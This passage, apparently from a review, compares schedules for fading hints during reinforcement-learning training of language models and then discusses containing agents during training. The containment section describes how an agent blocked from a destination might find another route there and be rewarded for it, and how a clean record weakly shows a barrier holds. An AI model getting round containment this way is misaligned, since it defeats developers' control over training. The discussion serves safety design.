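|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, medical questions | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Fang and colleagues, six mathematics tests | 55.5 | – | 60.8 | 62.6 |
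| Wang and colleagues, nine mathematics tests | 38.0 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 53.8 |

Fading guidance did best in every row, and in two rows constant guidance did worse than no guidance. The size of the effect varies a lot. In the second row, withdrawing the hints accounts for only 1.8 of the 7.1 points gained. The choice of hints mattered more. When Fang and colleagues used the first half of each solution as the hint instead of its most important steps, the average fell to 56.5.

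The large gap in the first row overstates the effect of the schedule, because the model with constant guidance saw the whole checklist before every answer. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the schedule, constant guidance still did much worse. They also found that slower, steadier fading did worse than the rapid drop. But with a version of the model that had no training in following instructions, constant guidance gave a higher writing score than training without guidance (43.4 against 40.1), though a lower medical score (21.7 against 42.0).

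Wang and colleagues compared several schedules for the weight of hinted answers. The schedule based on p, which responds to the learner, gave 53.8%, compared with 48.3% for a steady decline and 51.3% for a staged exponential decline, both fixed in advance. In their main comparison, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and lets the amount of help rise again. It reveals one more piece of the solution after a round in which every answer was wrong, and hides one after any success.

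### Where hints differ from acceleration rules

Unlike an override, which changes the agent's action, a hint changes only the model's input, so the model still selects every word and may not follow the hint. Hints also make dependence more likely, because a problem with a hint and the same problem without one are different inputs, and the network can learn to handle them differently. Wang and colleagues found that the changes that improved answers with hints were often almost unrelated to those that improved answers without them.

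A designer can write a general rule such as "move towards the goal" without knowing the best route, but Fang and colleagues took their hints from the correct solution to each problem. Their results therefore do not show how well a model would learn from advice that is only roughly right.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, the checklist is gone from the model's instructions after the first quarter of training, but another language model keeps using it to score the answers until training ends. A mistaken item would therefore continue to distort the reward after it stopped guiding the model directly.

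Finally, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, so the experiments support fading for guidance that saves time but do not show whether a model could safely do without a rule against doing damage.

### Containing language-model agents

Language models that learn by running programs or using websites need safety rules. A containment rule limits what the agent can reach, for example by allowing it to connect only to copies of websites made for training. It is a safety rule in the strict sense because even rare lapses would add up over many attempts.

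The software that carries out the agent's commands has to enforce a containment rule. Unlike a hint, the rule cannot simply be written in the instructions, because the model might disregard it. When the software blocks a connection, the agent receives an error message and training continues. The agent may learn that the command fails, but not that the destination is forbidden. If it then found another way to the same destination and earned a reward there, training would make that behaviour more likely.

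Containment has to work while the model is still learning and its behaviour changes from day to day, so rules about deployment come too late. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, apply to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from getting round oversight.

A safety case, as used in other industries, could be used to decide whether a training run may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training would have to explain which connections the software permits, who can change the list of permitted connections and how staff would notice a breach.

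A clean record would only weakly support such an argument. If an agent tried to get past a barrier 1,000 times and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and it might rise as the agent improved. If the agent never tried, the barrier would be untested. Developers cannot responsibly switch off a real system's containment to measure its effect, but they can run that comparison on an isolated imitation of a network.

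Training has an easier fallback than industrial control. A building still needs cooling when its agent fails, so Luo and colleagues had to keep a second controller ready. A developer who doubts a containment rule can pause the run, which delays the work and costs money but puts nothing else at risk.
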